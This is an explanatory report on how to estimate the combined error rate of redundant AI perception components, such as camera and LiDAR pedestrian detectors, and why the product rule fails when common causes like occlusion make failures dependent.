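# Statistical independence of AI components in a larger system, and how to verify their combined error rate

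## Component failures, system failures and the product rule

Many AI systems contain several components, each a model trained on data, and combine their outputs into one decision. An automated car, for example, may run one detector on camera images and another on data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and brake if either detector reports a pedestrian. The car's reliability depends on how often each detector fails and how often both fail on the same pedestrian. Developers usually know the separate failure rates much better than the combined rate, so they often estimate the combined rate by multiplying the separate ones. If each detector misses about 1% of pedestrians, this gives an estimate that both miss about 1 in 10,000. The estimate is correct only if the failures are statistically independent, but a parked van that hides a pedestrian from the camera usually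 hides the same pedestrian from the LiDAR.

Reliability engineers worked out the arithmetic for hardware long before anyone applied it to neural networks, and they also warned that redundant components can share a fault. *Reliability* (2002), a University of Texas textbook chapter, describes a spacecraft with three identical computers that vote on every result. According to the chapter, the vote is no better than a single computer if all three run the same program and that program contains an error.

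### What counts as a failure

In this report, a component is a part of the system with its own output that can be right or wrong. A demand is one occasion on which the system must perform its task, and a component fails on a demand when its output breaks a stated requirement. For image classifiers, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) defines failure as h(x) ≠ y, meaning that the network h, given the input x, returns something other than the correct label y. A pedestrian detector needs a more detailed requirement. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, gives the example of a car that must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and place them to within 1 metre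 along the road. Changing either distance changes the error rate, even if the detector stays the same.

The unit of counting matters at least as much. In an invented example, a car passes four pedestrians in four seconds while its camera records 40 frames. The detector finds three of the pedestrians in every frame. The fourth steps out from behind a parked van and isn't detected until frame 31, although the car had to start braking by frame 25.

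| Unit counted | What counts as a failure | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | At least one pedestrian is missing from the output | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Pedestrian in a frame | That pedestrian is missing from that frame | 30 of 160 | 19% |
| Pedestrian | The detector never finds them in any frame | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Encounter | The detector finds them too late for the car to stop | 1 of 4 | 25% |

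All four figures are correct, and only the last has much to do with whether somebody gets hurt.

Simulated crash tests show the same spread. In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) rebuilt scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, in a driving simulator and ran a camera detector on them. When a pedestrian emerged from behind parked vehicles, the car's own detector found the pedestrian in 13.97% of frames, but early enough to avoid a collision in 65.63% of runs. The miss rate was therefore 86% per frame and 34% per encounter. When a wall hid a cyclist, the detector found the cyclist in 5.12% of frames and about 33% of collisions were avoided; for a cyclist riding in plain view ahead, the figures were 89.20% and 100%. No fixed factor converts the per-frame rate into the per-encounter rate, because the timing of the missed frames matters. Missing frames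 scattered through an approach is much less harmful than missing the few just before the last moment to brake.

Counting objects has a different weakness, in that it gives them all equal weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine road users and makes no false detections. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 55.6%, and its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 100%. Two of the four misses are safety-critical, and one of these is a cyclist. Under the safety metric the paper proposes, missing the cyclist is enough to reduce the detector's score to zero.

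The error rate per encounter can also be low when the error rate per frame is fairly high. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues studied a LiDAR detector that missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. The tracker behind it, which carries detected objects forward in time, dropped an object only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash with a stationary car became unavoidable only if braking then stopped for about five more frames. A dangerous encounter therefore needed at least 14 missed frames, and Salay and colleagues bounded its probability at about 1 in 10,000. This bound assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, which they reject for unusual-looking cars.

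Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that an error should count as a failure only if it could lead to a safety incident, so a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has not necessarily failed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly treats a missed object as hazardous only inside a region of interest. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that fatal accidents involving driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that a human would have called uncritical, so anyone who leaves "harmless" frames out of the count should first show that they can tell which frames are harmless. The narrower definition seems right for a safety claim, but part of proving that claim is then justifying which errors the definition excludes.

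Failures of two components must also be counted in the same unit. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and a LiDAR delivers 10, "both failed on the same frame" has no clear meaning. Even at equal frame rates, two detectors that miss a pedestrian in different frames may each detect them in time. Counting encounters instead of frames avoids both problems, so the demand in the running example is one pedestrian whom the car must detect in time to stop.

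### Rates per demand and rates per hour

Safety targets are usually set per hour of driving, while detector error rates are measured per pedestrian. Werling and colleagues distinguish two cases. When dangerous situations are brief and separate, such as a vehicle cutting in, the failure rate per hour is the number of situations per hour times the probability of failing in each. If a car meets two pedestrians an hour for whom it must brake, and its system misses 1 in 10,000, it will miss one every 5,000 hours on average. When a situation lasts, such as following a truck for half an hour, there is no natural event to count. The failure rate per hour of driving is then the share of driving time spent in the situation times the failure rate per hour within it.

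Both calculations depend on the operating conditions, meaning the mix of places, weather, traffic or questions that the claimed error rate covers. A miss rate measured on sunny suburban streets is weak evidence of the miss rate in a city centre in the rain.

### Independence and the product rule

Let A be the event that the camera detector misses a given pedestrian, and B the event that the LiDAR detector misses the same pedestrian. P(A) and P(B) are the marginal error rates: how often each detector fails, whatever the other does. P(A and B) is the joint error rate. The two events are statistically independent if

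P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

An equivalent condition, provided that A can happen at all, is

P(B|A) = P(B),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B among the demands on which A has occurred. Learning that the camera missed a pedestrian then gives no reason to expect a LiDAR miss. The two conditions match because P(B|A) is by definition P(A and B) divided by P(A).

Of 10,000 pedestrians, the camera and LiDAR detectors each miss 100. If their errors are independent, the LiDAR detector misses 1% of the 100 pedestrians the camera missed, which is one person. The product rule gives the same joint error rate, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if many of those 100 pedestrians were standing behind parked vans, the LiDAR detector might miss 40 of the 100 instead. Each detector would still have a marginal error rate of 1%, so testing either one alone would give the same result as before, but the joint error rate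 would be 0.4%, 40 times what the product rule predicts.

Engineers often use "independent" to mean something weaker than statistical independence. Weast calls two sensing channels independent when each could drive the car without the other, one with only cameras and the other with radar and LiDAR. This separation helps when mud covers a camera lens, for instance, but it doesn't establish statistical independence, which depends on which pedestrians each channel misses. Within a few lines, Weast moves from the weaker sense to the statistical one, reasoning that if each channel goes 10,000 hours between safety-relevant failures, the pair should go 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million hours. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, still makes a milder version of the claim on its *True Redundancy* page. It says that adding a radar-LiDAR subsystem to a camera subsystem gives a "significantly higher"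 mean time between failures, but it doesn't give a multiplied figure.

Weast's calculation would have a second problem even if the channels were perfectly independent. A rate per hour is not a probability, so the result of multiplying two rates depends on how close together two failures must be to count as simultaneous. The pair goes 100 million hours between joint failures if the two failures must fall within the same hour, but 6 billion hours if they must fall within the same minute. The product rule applies to probabilities per demand, and any conversion to hours should come after the multiplication.

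### How structure turns component failures into system failures

The system error rate is how often the whole system fails once its components' outputs are combined, and it depends on the rule that combines them. Engineers call a system parallel, or its components redundant, when any one working component is enough, and series when all must work. "Series" describes the effect of a failure and need not match the wiring. Between the two lies the k-out-of-n system, which works when at least k of its n components work; two-out-of-three voting is the usual example. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the components' marginal error rates, independence gives these results:

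| Structure | The system fails when | Failure probability under independence | With 1% per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two suffices | Both fail | p₁p₂ | 0.01% |
| Both of two must work | At least one fails | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 1.99% |
| Two of three must work | At least two fail | p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ | 0.03% |

The first three terms of the voting formula add up the probabilities that each pair fails. A triple failure contains three pairs, so the sum counts it three times, and the last term subtracts two of those. A system that needs k of its n components to work fails when at least n − k + 1 of them fail. If all the components have the same error rate p, the binomial formula gives the probability of this as the sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over every j from n − k + 1 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n.

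A NASA worksheet, Adams's *Binomial Distribution And The "k-out-of-n" Case*, shows how much a system's reliability depends on how many of its parts must work. Three parts that each work 90% of the time give a system that works 99.9% of the time if one is enough, 97.2% if two must work and 72.9% if all three must. In another example, eight helicopters, each 80% reliable, are sent on a rescue that needs six. The mission succeeds with probability 0.797, so even with two spares it is almost exactly as reliable as a single helicopter. The worksheet notes that the calculation does not consider common causes of failure. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, likewise lists independence among the assumptions of its series model.

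Werling and colleagues apply the voting formula to pedestrians. Three sensors of different types miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors report a pedestrian. To avoid treating a sensor with no observed misses as perfect, they set the three error rates at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The formula gives a system miss rate of about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the combined system as a black box, they would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as many encounters. This saving makes the product rule appealing, but it depends entirely on independence, which Werling and colleagues assume here only for what they call a first analysis.

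Some systems have no component error rates to multiply. In early fusion, one model reads the camera and LiDAR data together and produces a single output. It may well outperform two separate detectors, but it produces no separate camera or LiDAR answers to check for errors. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that such a design allows only direct testing of the whole system. Running the model with one sensor switched off does not give the component error rates, because it measures how the model performs on a kind of input that may not have appeared in training.

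### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a pedestrian who is there or report one who is not, so a pair of detectors has two system error rates, and the rule for combining their reports affects them in opposite ways. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, the pair is a parallel structure for misses, because both must miss, and a series structure for false alarms, because one false report is enough. If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1% of empty-road occasions, and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.01% of pedestrians and brakes unnecessarily on 1.99% of empty-road occasions. If the car brakes only when both report a pedestrian, the pair misses 1.99% of pedestrians and brakes unnecessarily on 0.01% of empty-road occasions.

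Under the either-detection rule, shared misses therefore raise the system's miss rate, but shared false alarms cause fewer false brakings than separate ones. If a reflection fools both detectors at once, the car brakes once instead of twice. Werling and colleagues explain that two-out-of-three voting is a compromise, because one sensor's error alone can cause neither a miss nor a false braking.

False alarms can be dangerous. Weast treats them mainly as a matter of comfort, so long as other drivers keep a safe distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) also counts false detections, which it calls "ghosts", as safety-critical, because braking hard at speed can be dangerous when another car is close behind. A claim about a combined error rate that gives only the miss rate leaves out any increase in false alarms from the rule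 used to combine the components.

### What dependence does to the product rule

Positive dependence means that a failure of one component makes a failure of the other more likely. For redundant components, the product rule then underestimates the system's failure rate, because the system fails with probability P(A) × P(B|A), and P(B|A) is larger than P(B). When both components must be right, the system fails with probability P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). A larger overlap lowers this failure rate because more of the failures occur on the same demands, so multiplying the two success rates overestimates how often the system fails.

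Wrongly assuming independence causes a much larger error for a redundant pair than for a system that needs both components. If each component has an error rate of 1%, both fail together on at most 1% of demands. A system that needs both therefore fails on between 1% and 2% of demands, however dependent the failures are, and the independent figure of 1.99% is wrong by a factor of two at worst. A redundant pair can fail on as many as 1% of demands where the product rule predicts 0.01%, a factor of 100. With 40 joint misses per 10,000 pedestrians, the failure rate of the system that needs both falls from 1.99% to 1.6%, while the redundant pair's rises from 0.01% to 0.4%. Dependence also raises the failure rate of majority voting. If three detectors always fail together, the system's miss rate is 1% instead of 0.03%.

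Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a majority vote of three sensing subsystems and allowed some dependence between them, requiring only that P(A and B) be at most c × P(A) × P(B) for some constant c. They showed that if each subsystem misses at most a fraction p of dangerous situations, the vote misses at most 3cp². With p = 1%, the bound is 0.03% when c = 1. When c = 40, the value in the parked-van example, the bound is 1.2%, which is worse than one detector alone, so it doesn't show that voting helps. The researchers defend a modest c by arguing that the sensors err differently in bad weather, when cameras miss objects and LiDAR reports objects that aren't there. This is reasonable for fog, but it doesn't apply to the pedestrian behind the van, whom neither sensor can detect. Even if the detectors are conditionally independent, meaning independent among pedestrians with the same degree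 of occlusion, a mixture of visible and hidden pedestrians is enough to push the joint miss rate above the product of the individual rates.

### Estimates and confidence bounds

So far we have treated error rates as known, but in practice they are estimated from tests, and a test can go well by luck. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians. The estimated miss rate is 1%, but a detector with a true rate of 1.3% could easily have produced the same result. An upper confidence bound allows for such luck. Here the 95% upper bound is about 1.7%, because if the true rate were that high, a test of this size would show more than 10 misses about 95% of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues reason that either the true rate is below the bound or the test produced a rare result.

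The 95% confidence level means that at least 95% of the bounds testers calculate this way will lie above the true rates, provided that the tests sample the operating conditions fairly. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this detector's true rate is below 1.7%.

Ranking conditions by the upper confidence bounds on their failure rates can reverse the order given by the measured rates. The LiDAR detector that Salay and colleagues tested missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones, so crowded scenes looked slightly easier. The upper bounds of the 99% confidence intervals were 6.7% for ordinary frames and 11.0% for crowded ones, where the sample was much smaller, and crowded scenes contributed most of the calculated risk. The 11.0% bound is itself too low, because it comes from a normal approximation that works poorly with only three missed frames.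 An exact binomial calculation puts it near 15%.

Multiplying two bounds also lowers the confidence level. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence that both hold is only 90%. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore require 97.5% confidence in each of two bounds to get 95% confidence in their product. Two upper bounds of 1.7% multiply to about 3 in 10,000, but that figure still assumes independence. More testing of each detector on its own would tighten both bounds but would not show whether the detectors fail independently.

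### The order of the work

The first step is to define failure, the counting unit and the operating conditions, because a joint error rate exists only for failures on the same demands. The second is to look for common causes, which are conditions such as occlusion that raise the failure probability of several components at once. These causes show which groups of demands need their own error rates, and those rates can be used to calculate a joint rate without assuming overall independence. The third step is to measure failures on demands that every component faced and check whether they coincide as often as the calculation predicts. The last and most expensive step is to test the whole system, which can expose failures that arise between components and that no component test would have caught.

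## Finding the causes that components share

A calculation of the joint error rate can account only for the common causes that someone has identified, so analysts have to list those causes first.

One way to begin is to list each component's failures separately. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, did this for a vehicle camera using failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers record how each part of a device can fail, why, and with what effect. They split the camera into five parts, from the lens to the image processor, noted whether each failure alters the image or removes it, and then searched the literature for failures they had missed. They could not rank the failures by risk because they lacked reference data.

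The causes matter more than the ranking for a combined error rate. Heat, ice, sand and condensation are all on the camera's list, and would probably appear on a similar list for the LiDAR. Any cause on both lists is a candidate common cause. Engineers are much less likely to find causes outside the devices this way, such as the street in front of the car or the images in the training data, so it helps to go through possible causes by origin as well.

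### The scene

The parked van hides the person from both the camera and the LiDAR because both need a clear line of sight. Both sensors are working, and two detectors from different companies with no shared code would still miss the same person. Radar does little better because metal reflects radio waves, though it occasionally picks up an echo that travels under the van. Only a sensor with a different vantage point would reliably help.

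Some objects are hard to detect even in plain view. Werling and colleagues give the example of stationary objects, which radar and LiDAR algorithms sometimes fail to separate from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car. Radar uses radio waves and LiDAR uses light, but the difficulty they share is in interpreting the measurements, because a stopped car is as still as the barrier and signpost behind it. Werling and colleagues propose measuring each sensor's miss rate separately for each type of scenario. A scenario with a stopped car then calls for the miss rate for stationary objects.

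Causes in the scene also depend on one another. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) illustrates this with invented data for two redundant sensors. Occlusion and object size directly affect the first sensor, while traffic density and distance directly affect the second. Dense traffic also hides more objects, so it harms the first sensor through occlusion. A fault tree, the usual diagram for tracing a system failure back to its causes, leaves this link out because it requires independent base events. When Gansch and colleagues added this link, the system's failure probability became about 30% more sensitive to occlusion. Checking what causes each listed cause can help find such links.

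### Weather, dirt and different sensing physics

Engineers often combine different types of sensor so that the same weather won't make all of them fail. This protects against some shared causes of failure but not others.

| Cause | Sensors it affects | What a different type of sensor achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun shining into the lens | Camera | Radar keeps measuring distances |
| Fog | Camera and LiDAR | Radar is largely unaffected |
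| Rain, snow or mud on the sensor covers | Camera, LiDAR and radar | Some relief, because the effects differ in strength |
| Stationary object | Radar and LiDAR | A camera detector may recognise the object by its appearance |
| Parked van in the line of sight | Camera, LiDAR and usually radar | Very little |

The sensor paired with a camera determines which common causes of error remain. Fog degrades both cameras and LiDAR but has little effect on radar.

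The entries for sun, fog, rain, snow and mud follow *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), a catalogue of faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings. They sort faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, the last of which arise when several causes interact. They note that software that combines sensor data often treats the sensors' faults as independent, which they consider reasonable for isolated weather conditions such as low sun. Their catalogue suggests that they accept this assumption too broadly, since rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt can each affect all three sensors.

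A cause belongs on the list of common causes if a single occurrence can reach several components. Rain belongs there because it falls on all the sensors at once. Any sensor's driver program can crash, but a crash usually stops only one sensor, so a fault that can affect every sensor is not always a common cause.

Weather can also affect the sensors and the rest of the car at the same time. Werling and colleagues note that rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. They also describe a backup in which the car brakes to a safe stop if the steering control fails, but on an icy road the brakes may be no more use than the steering.

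### Shared hardware, clocks and calibration

Sensors that work on different principles may still depend on the same supporting hardware. If one fuse feeds both the camera and the LiDAR, both lose power when it blows, and a knock to a shared roof rack can misalign both. One device can also damage another. Ceccarelli and Secci mention that a LiDAR's laser can seriously damage a camera's image sensor, although they call this very rare.

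Possenti and colleagues single out calibration, software and synergistic faults as the ones most likely to defeat redundancy. Calibration establishes where each of the car's sensors points. It can shift gradually through ageing and vibration, or suddenly after a collision or repair. Each sensor still appears to work, but the sensors no longer place objects in the same positions. With a one-degree error, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side, which may be enough to place them on the pavement instead of in the road.

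Software faults inside the sensors can freeze or delay their data before the car combines it. The most severe timing fault in Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection toolkit delays camera and LiDAR frames by 0.8 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 11 metres. If both sensors get their timestamps from the same faulty clock, comparing the timestamps will not reveal the error.

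Synergistic faults are harder to list because so many combinations are possible. A crack in a lens can let in moisture, and together the crack and the condensation scatter light in ways that neither would alone. A slight misalignment combined with fog can disrupt the matching of camera and LiDAR data. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations by pairing the single faults in their catalogue, so they are candidates for testing and may not reflect what happens on the road.

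The toolkit has 94 routines for adding faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. It processes the three data streams independently, so a tester who wants to simulate rain on the whole car has to schedule matching faults in each. The severity levels have not yet been calibrated against damaged sensors, so the results can show how sensitive a system is to a fault but not its error rate.

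Shared inputs are easy to overlook when an architecture diagram shows separate channels. In the BMW example, radar, camera and LiDAR channels each decide whether to request emergency braking, and the car brakes if two of them agree. Every channel's decision depends on the car's own speed and on an estimate of where the lane is. If the same wrong lane estimate reaches all three, they can all place a stopped car in the next lane, even if each detects the car correctly. Werling and colleagues call the channels "mostly" independent and, for simplicity, leave out errors in the speed and the lane estimate.

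### Training data, labels and specifications

Two pedestrian detectors that share no hardware or software on the car can still have learned the same mistakes. If their training data contain few people in wheelchairs, both will probably be poor at detecting them. Two models adapted from the same pretrained network may also inherit the same weaknesses, whether they detect pedestrians or check each other's answers.

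In Werling and colleagues' example, developers train the radar, LiDAR and camera networks on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. They also check the training and evaluation software, since an error there could affect all three networks. Separate datasets can still lack the same cases. For example, if two fleets collect data on the same motorways in the same summer, neither dataset will include pedestrians in snow. Developers therefore have to measure how the networks' errors correlate to know how much the separate datasets have helped.

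Shared labels can make detectors fail together even when their raw data differ. Suppose that annotators draw boxes around people in camera images, and software copies the boxes into the LiDAR data. If the annotators overlook half-hidden pedestrians, those pedestrians are treated as background in both training sets, and both detectors learn to ignore people who look like them. If the test labels come from the same process, both misses count as correct answers, so the joint failure doesn't appear in the test results.

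A shared specification can also cause components to fail together. Werling and colleagues note that many software faults come from poor or incorrect specifications rather than programming errors. If a specification defines a pedestrian as someone at least one metre tall, two teams working separately can each build a detector that meets it, and both detectors may miss a toddler. To check for such gaps, someone who wrote neither the specification nor the labels can look through a sample of raw scenes and mark what a car should detect.

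### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions of electronic systems in road vehicles, includes a procedure called dependent failure analysis that covers some of these causes. Engineers look for two kinds of link between elements that are supposed to be independent. In a common cause failure, one event disables several elements, as with the shared fuse. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another's. For each plausible link, the engineers change the design or explain why the link is acceptable. A typical change is to keep two programs in separate areas of memory so that neither can overwrite the other's data.

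ISO, the international standards body, lists this analysis in the scope of part 9 of the standard. The same page excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them. This is a large exclusion for learned components, because when the camera and LiDAR detectors both miss the pedestrian behind the van, both are running exactly as their developers built them. An engineer could do the analysis correctly and confirm that the detectors have separate power supplies, processors and software, without ever listing the van as a shared cause of their misses.

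A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from performance limits, along with the "triggering conditions", such as fog, that expose those limits. Gansch and colleagues report that it recommends tracing these hazards with system-theoretic process analysis and an adapted form of fault tree, combined with statistics on how often the triggering conditions occur. A triggering condition that affects two sensors is a common cause, so the van example falls under this standard. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard suggests translating a limit on the vehicle's overall risk into performance targets for components but doesn't clearly explain how.

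ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. It also covers systematic errors and random hardware errors. According to Werling and colleagues, the document assumes that someone has already set error-rate targets for the AI component. If they are right, a developer can follow all three documents and still have no method for calculating how often two healthy detectors fail together. This may change, because ISO marked part 9 of ISO 26262 for revision in July 2024 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

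Compound faults can be missed because they come partly under each of two standards. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262 and environmental ones to ISO 21448, so the cracked lens with condensation inside it belongs partly to each. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may reasonably expect the other to have dealt with it.

### Why learned channels cannot use decomposition

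ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Higher levels require more rigorous and more expensive development, so the standard allows decomposition, in which redundant elements with lower levels fulfil a requirement with a higher one. For example, two ASIL B elements can fulfil an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent and each complies with the original requirement by itself. The second condition makes sense for software faults, because if a bug disables one element, the other must fulfil the requirement alone.

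Werling and colleagues explain that BMW's framework cannot use this rule for its learned sensor channels. In their example, a stopped car sticks out into the lane, and the system is allowed to fail to avoid it at most 5 times in 10 million. Each channel's estimated miss rate is between 1 and 3 in 1,000. No channel comes close to meeting the requirement by itself, so each must keep its original integrity level.

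The redundancy protects against bugs only partly. If a bug disables the best of the three channels, the vote succeeds only when both of the others detect the car. Assuming independence, the miss rate then rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200. Werling and colleagues suggest that a numerical analysis of both software faults and performance limits could show when a lower level is safe, but the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions, perhaps in a revised standard.

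### Factor screening

When experts discuss possible shared causes, they produce a list that is too long to test in full and partly wrong. Factor screening identifies which conditions matter. Sensor specialists first propose factors and a realistic range for each. They then vary the factors in a planned set of test-track runs and fit a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor changes the result. Werling and colleagues advise recording the raw sensor data so that engineers can test later versions of the software on it without going back to the track.

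They illustrate the method with the stopped car in the lane. The result of interest is the distance at which one sensor channel detects the car, and there are four candidate factors: how far the stopped car is offset to the side (0.5 or 1.5 metres), its angle (0° or 30°), the speed of the approaching car (8 or 17 metres per second) and the rain (none or 3 millimetres an hour). The simplest plan is to start with every factor at its low value and raise one at a time. A full factorial design tests every combination instead. The two plans need about the same number of runs:

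| | One factor at a time | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 5 | 16 |
| Runs per combination | 20 | 6 |
| Total runs | 100 | 96 |
| Effects found | Offset, speed | Offset, speed, angle, and the interaction of angle and speed |

Werling and colleagues simulated the results from a known formula, so they could check both answers. With each factor coded as −1 for its low value and +1 for its high value, the formula was

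y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + ε,

where x₁ is the offset, x₂ the angle, x₃ the speed and ε random noise. Rain has no effect and does not appear. At low speed, x₃ is −1, so the two terms that contain the angle become −2x₂ + 2x₂ and cancel out. At high speed they add up to −4x₂, and turning the stopped car from 0° to 30° lowers the result by 8 units. The one-at-a-time plan changed the angle only at low speed, where it makes no difference, and so missed it. More runs of the same plan would not have helped.

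The factorial design also gave confidence intervals about a third narrower with four fewer runs, because every run provides information about every factor. For each factor, it compares 48 runs at the high value with 48 at the low value, while the simpler plan compares only 20 with 20.

Angle and speed interact in the same way as the crack and the condensation, and anyone who tests possible causes only one at a time will probably miss compound faults. But the number of combinations doubles with each factor, so ten factors need 1,024 runs before any are repeated. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend reduced designs for longer lists, which need fewer runs because they assume that most interactions are negligible. This is usually sensible, but the design should still include any compound fault that the experts already suspect.

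Screening normally drops weak factors, but Werling and colleagues make an exception for a weak factor that affects several redundant components. For example, a condition that is present for 1% of pedestrians and makes each detector miss 20% of them adds only about 0.2 percentage points to either detector's miss rate. But even if the detectors fail independently when the condition is present, both miss 4% of those pedestrians, which is 4 out of every 10,000 pedestrians overall. Under the product rule, two detectors with 1% miss rates would both miss only 1 in 10,000. Separate teams screening the camera and the LiDAR may each reasonably drop this factor, so they should compare their lists before removing anything.

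For common situations, recordings from cars already on the road may be enough to identify the factors. But conditions on the road vary together, so correlations in the recordings can mislead. In a constructed example from Gansch and colleagues, a camera detector does better in bright light because weather affects both the brightness and the detector. Brightness itself makes detection slightly worse. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened the images would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. A designed experiment avoids this mistake because the testers set the conditions themselves.

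Engineers cannot vary some of the shared causes on a test track. Instead, they can add errors in speed, timing or alignment when they reprocess the recordings, and study shared training data by retraining one of the detectors. A human reviewer has to check labels and specifications. The factors that remain after screening later become part of a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which.

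### How a missing cause comes to light

Statistical screening cannot prove that a factor has no effect, and experiments can test only the factors someone has proposed. If the list of factors is incomplete, the first sign is often that the two detectors keep missing the same pedestrians in the test data, even when reviewers compare only pedestrians who match on every listed condition. Reviewers then have to go through the joint misses one by one and look for what else they have in common.

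Other causes appear only after release. Developers may have overlooked a scenario, or traffic may change, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every case where a customer's car brings itself to a safe stop. If unexpected incidents cluster on one stretch of road, the company switches the system off there.

This kind of monitoring depends on the car reacting to something. If the camera and the LiDAR both miss a pedestrian, the car may drive on, and its log will look as if the road had been empty. To find such cases, the developer needs evidence from outside the pair, such as a third sensor, a driver who suddenly brakes or a crash report. Once reviewers identify a new cause, they should test it on every component, including those that have not failed, and recalculate any joint error rate that was calculated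 without it.

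## Calculating the joint error rate when failures are dependent

Once engineers know that occlusion affects both detectors, they can calculate how much it raises the joint error rate. The simplest way is to divide the demands into groups, then measure each detector's miss rate and apply the product rule within each group.

### The occlusion example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100,000 pedestrians for whom a car must brake, 2% are heavily occluded, mostly by parked vans. The camera and LiDAR detectors each miss 40% of the occluded pedestrians and 0.2% of the rest. Within each group, the two detectors fail independently.

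| | Pedestrians | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily occluded | 2,000 | 800 | 800 | 320 |
| All others | 98,000 | 196 | 196 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100,000 | 996 | 996 | 320.4 |

Each detector has a marginal error rate of 0.996%, so the product rule gives a joint error rate of about 0.0099%, or 10 pedestrians in 100,000. The true joint rate is 0.32%, or 320 in 100,000, which is 32 times higher.

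Neither detector influences the other. A camera miss makes a LiDAR miss more likely only because it suggests that the pedestrian was heavily occluded. The LiDAR misses 40% of heavily occluded pedestrians, who make up 2% of all pedestrians but 80% of those the camera misses. P(B|A), the probability that the LiDAR misses a pedestrian the camera has missed, is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%.

Suppose developers improve both detectors until they never miss a pedestrian in plain view. Each marginal rate falls from 0.996% to 0.8%. The product rule's estimate falls by about a third, to 0.0064%, but the true joint rate stays at 0.32%. Progress on easy cases can therefore make the product rule more misleading, because a larger share of the remaining failures has a common cause.

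If the car has a third detector of the same kind and brakes when at least two of the three report a pedestrian, it misses 35.2% of the heavily occluded pedestrians and almost none of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.705%, which is less than a third lower than a single detector's. If the detectors failed independently, the rate would be 0.030%.

### Variation in difficulty

The same calculation works for any number of groups, even if every demand has its own failure probability. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of a large hypothetical population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. In the occlusion example, θ is 0.4 for a heavily occluded pedestrian and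 0.002 for anyone else.

Let E[θ] be the average of θ over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. This is the marginal error rate. If two components fail independently on any given demand x, both fail on it with probability θ(x)², so the joint error rate is the average of the squares, E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how widely it varies around its average, is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

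P(A and B) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint error rate given by the product rule, and the second is the amount that rule leaves out. In the occlusion example, E[θ]² is 0.0000992 and the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.4 − 0.002)², or 0.00310. Their sum is 0.32%, as before, and the variance makes up 97% of it.

A variance is never negative, so under these assumptions the product rule never overestimates the joint rate. It is exact only if the variance is zero, which requires every demand that can occur to be equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure probability does not imply independence, because the dependence comes from how much that probability varies across demands. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the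 time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

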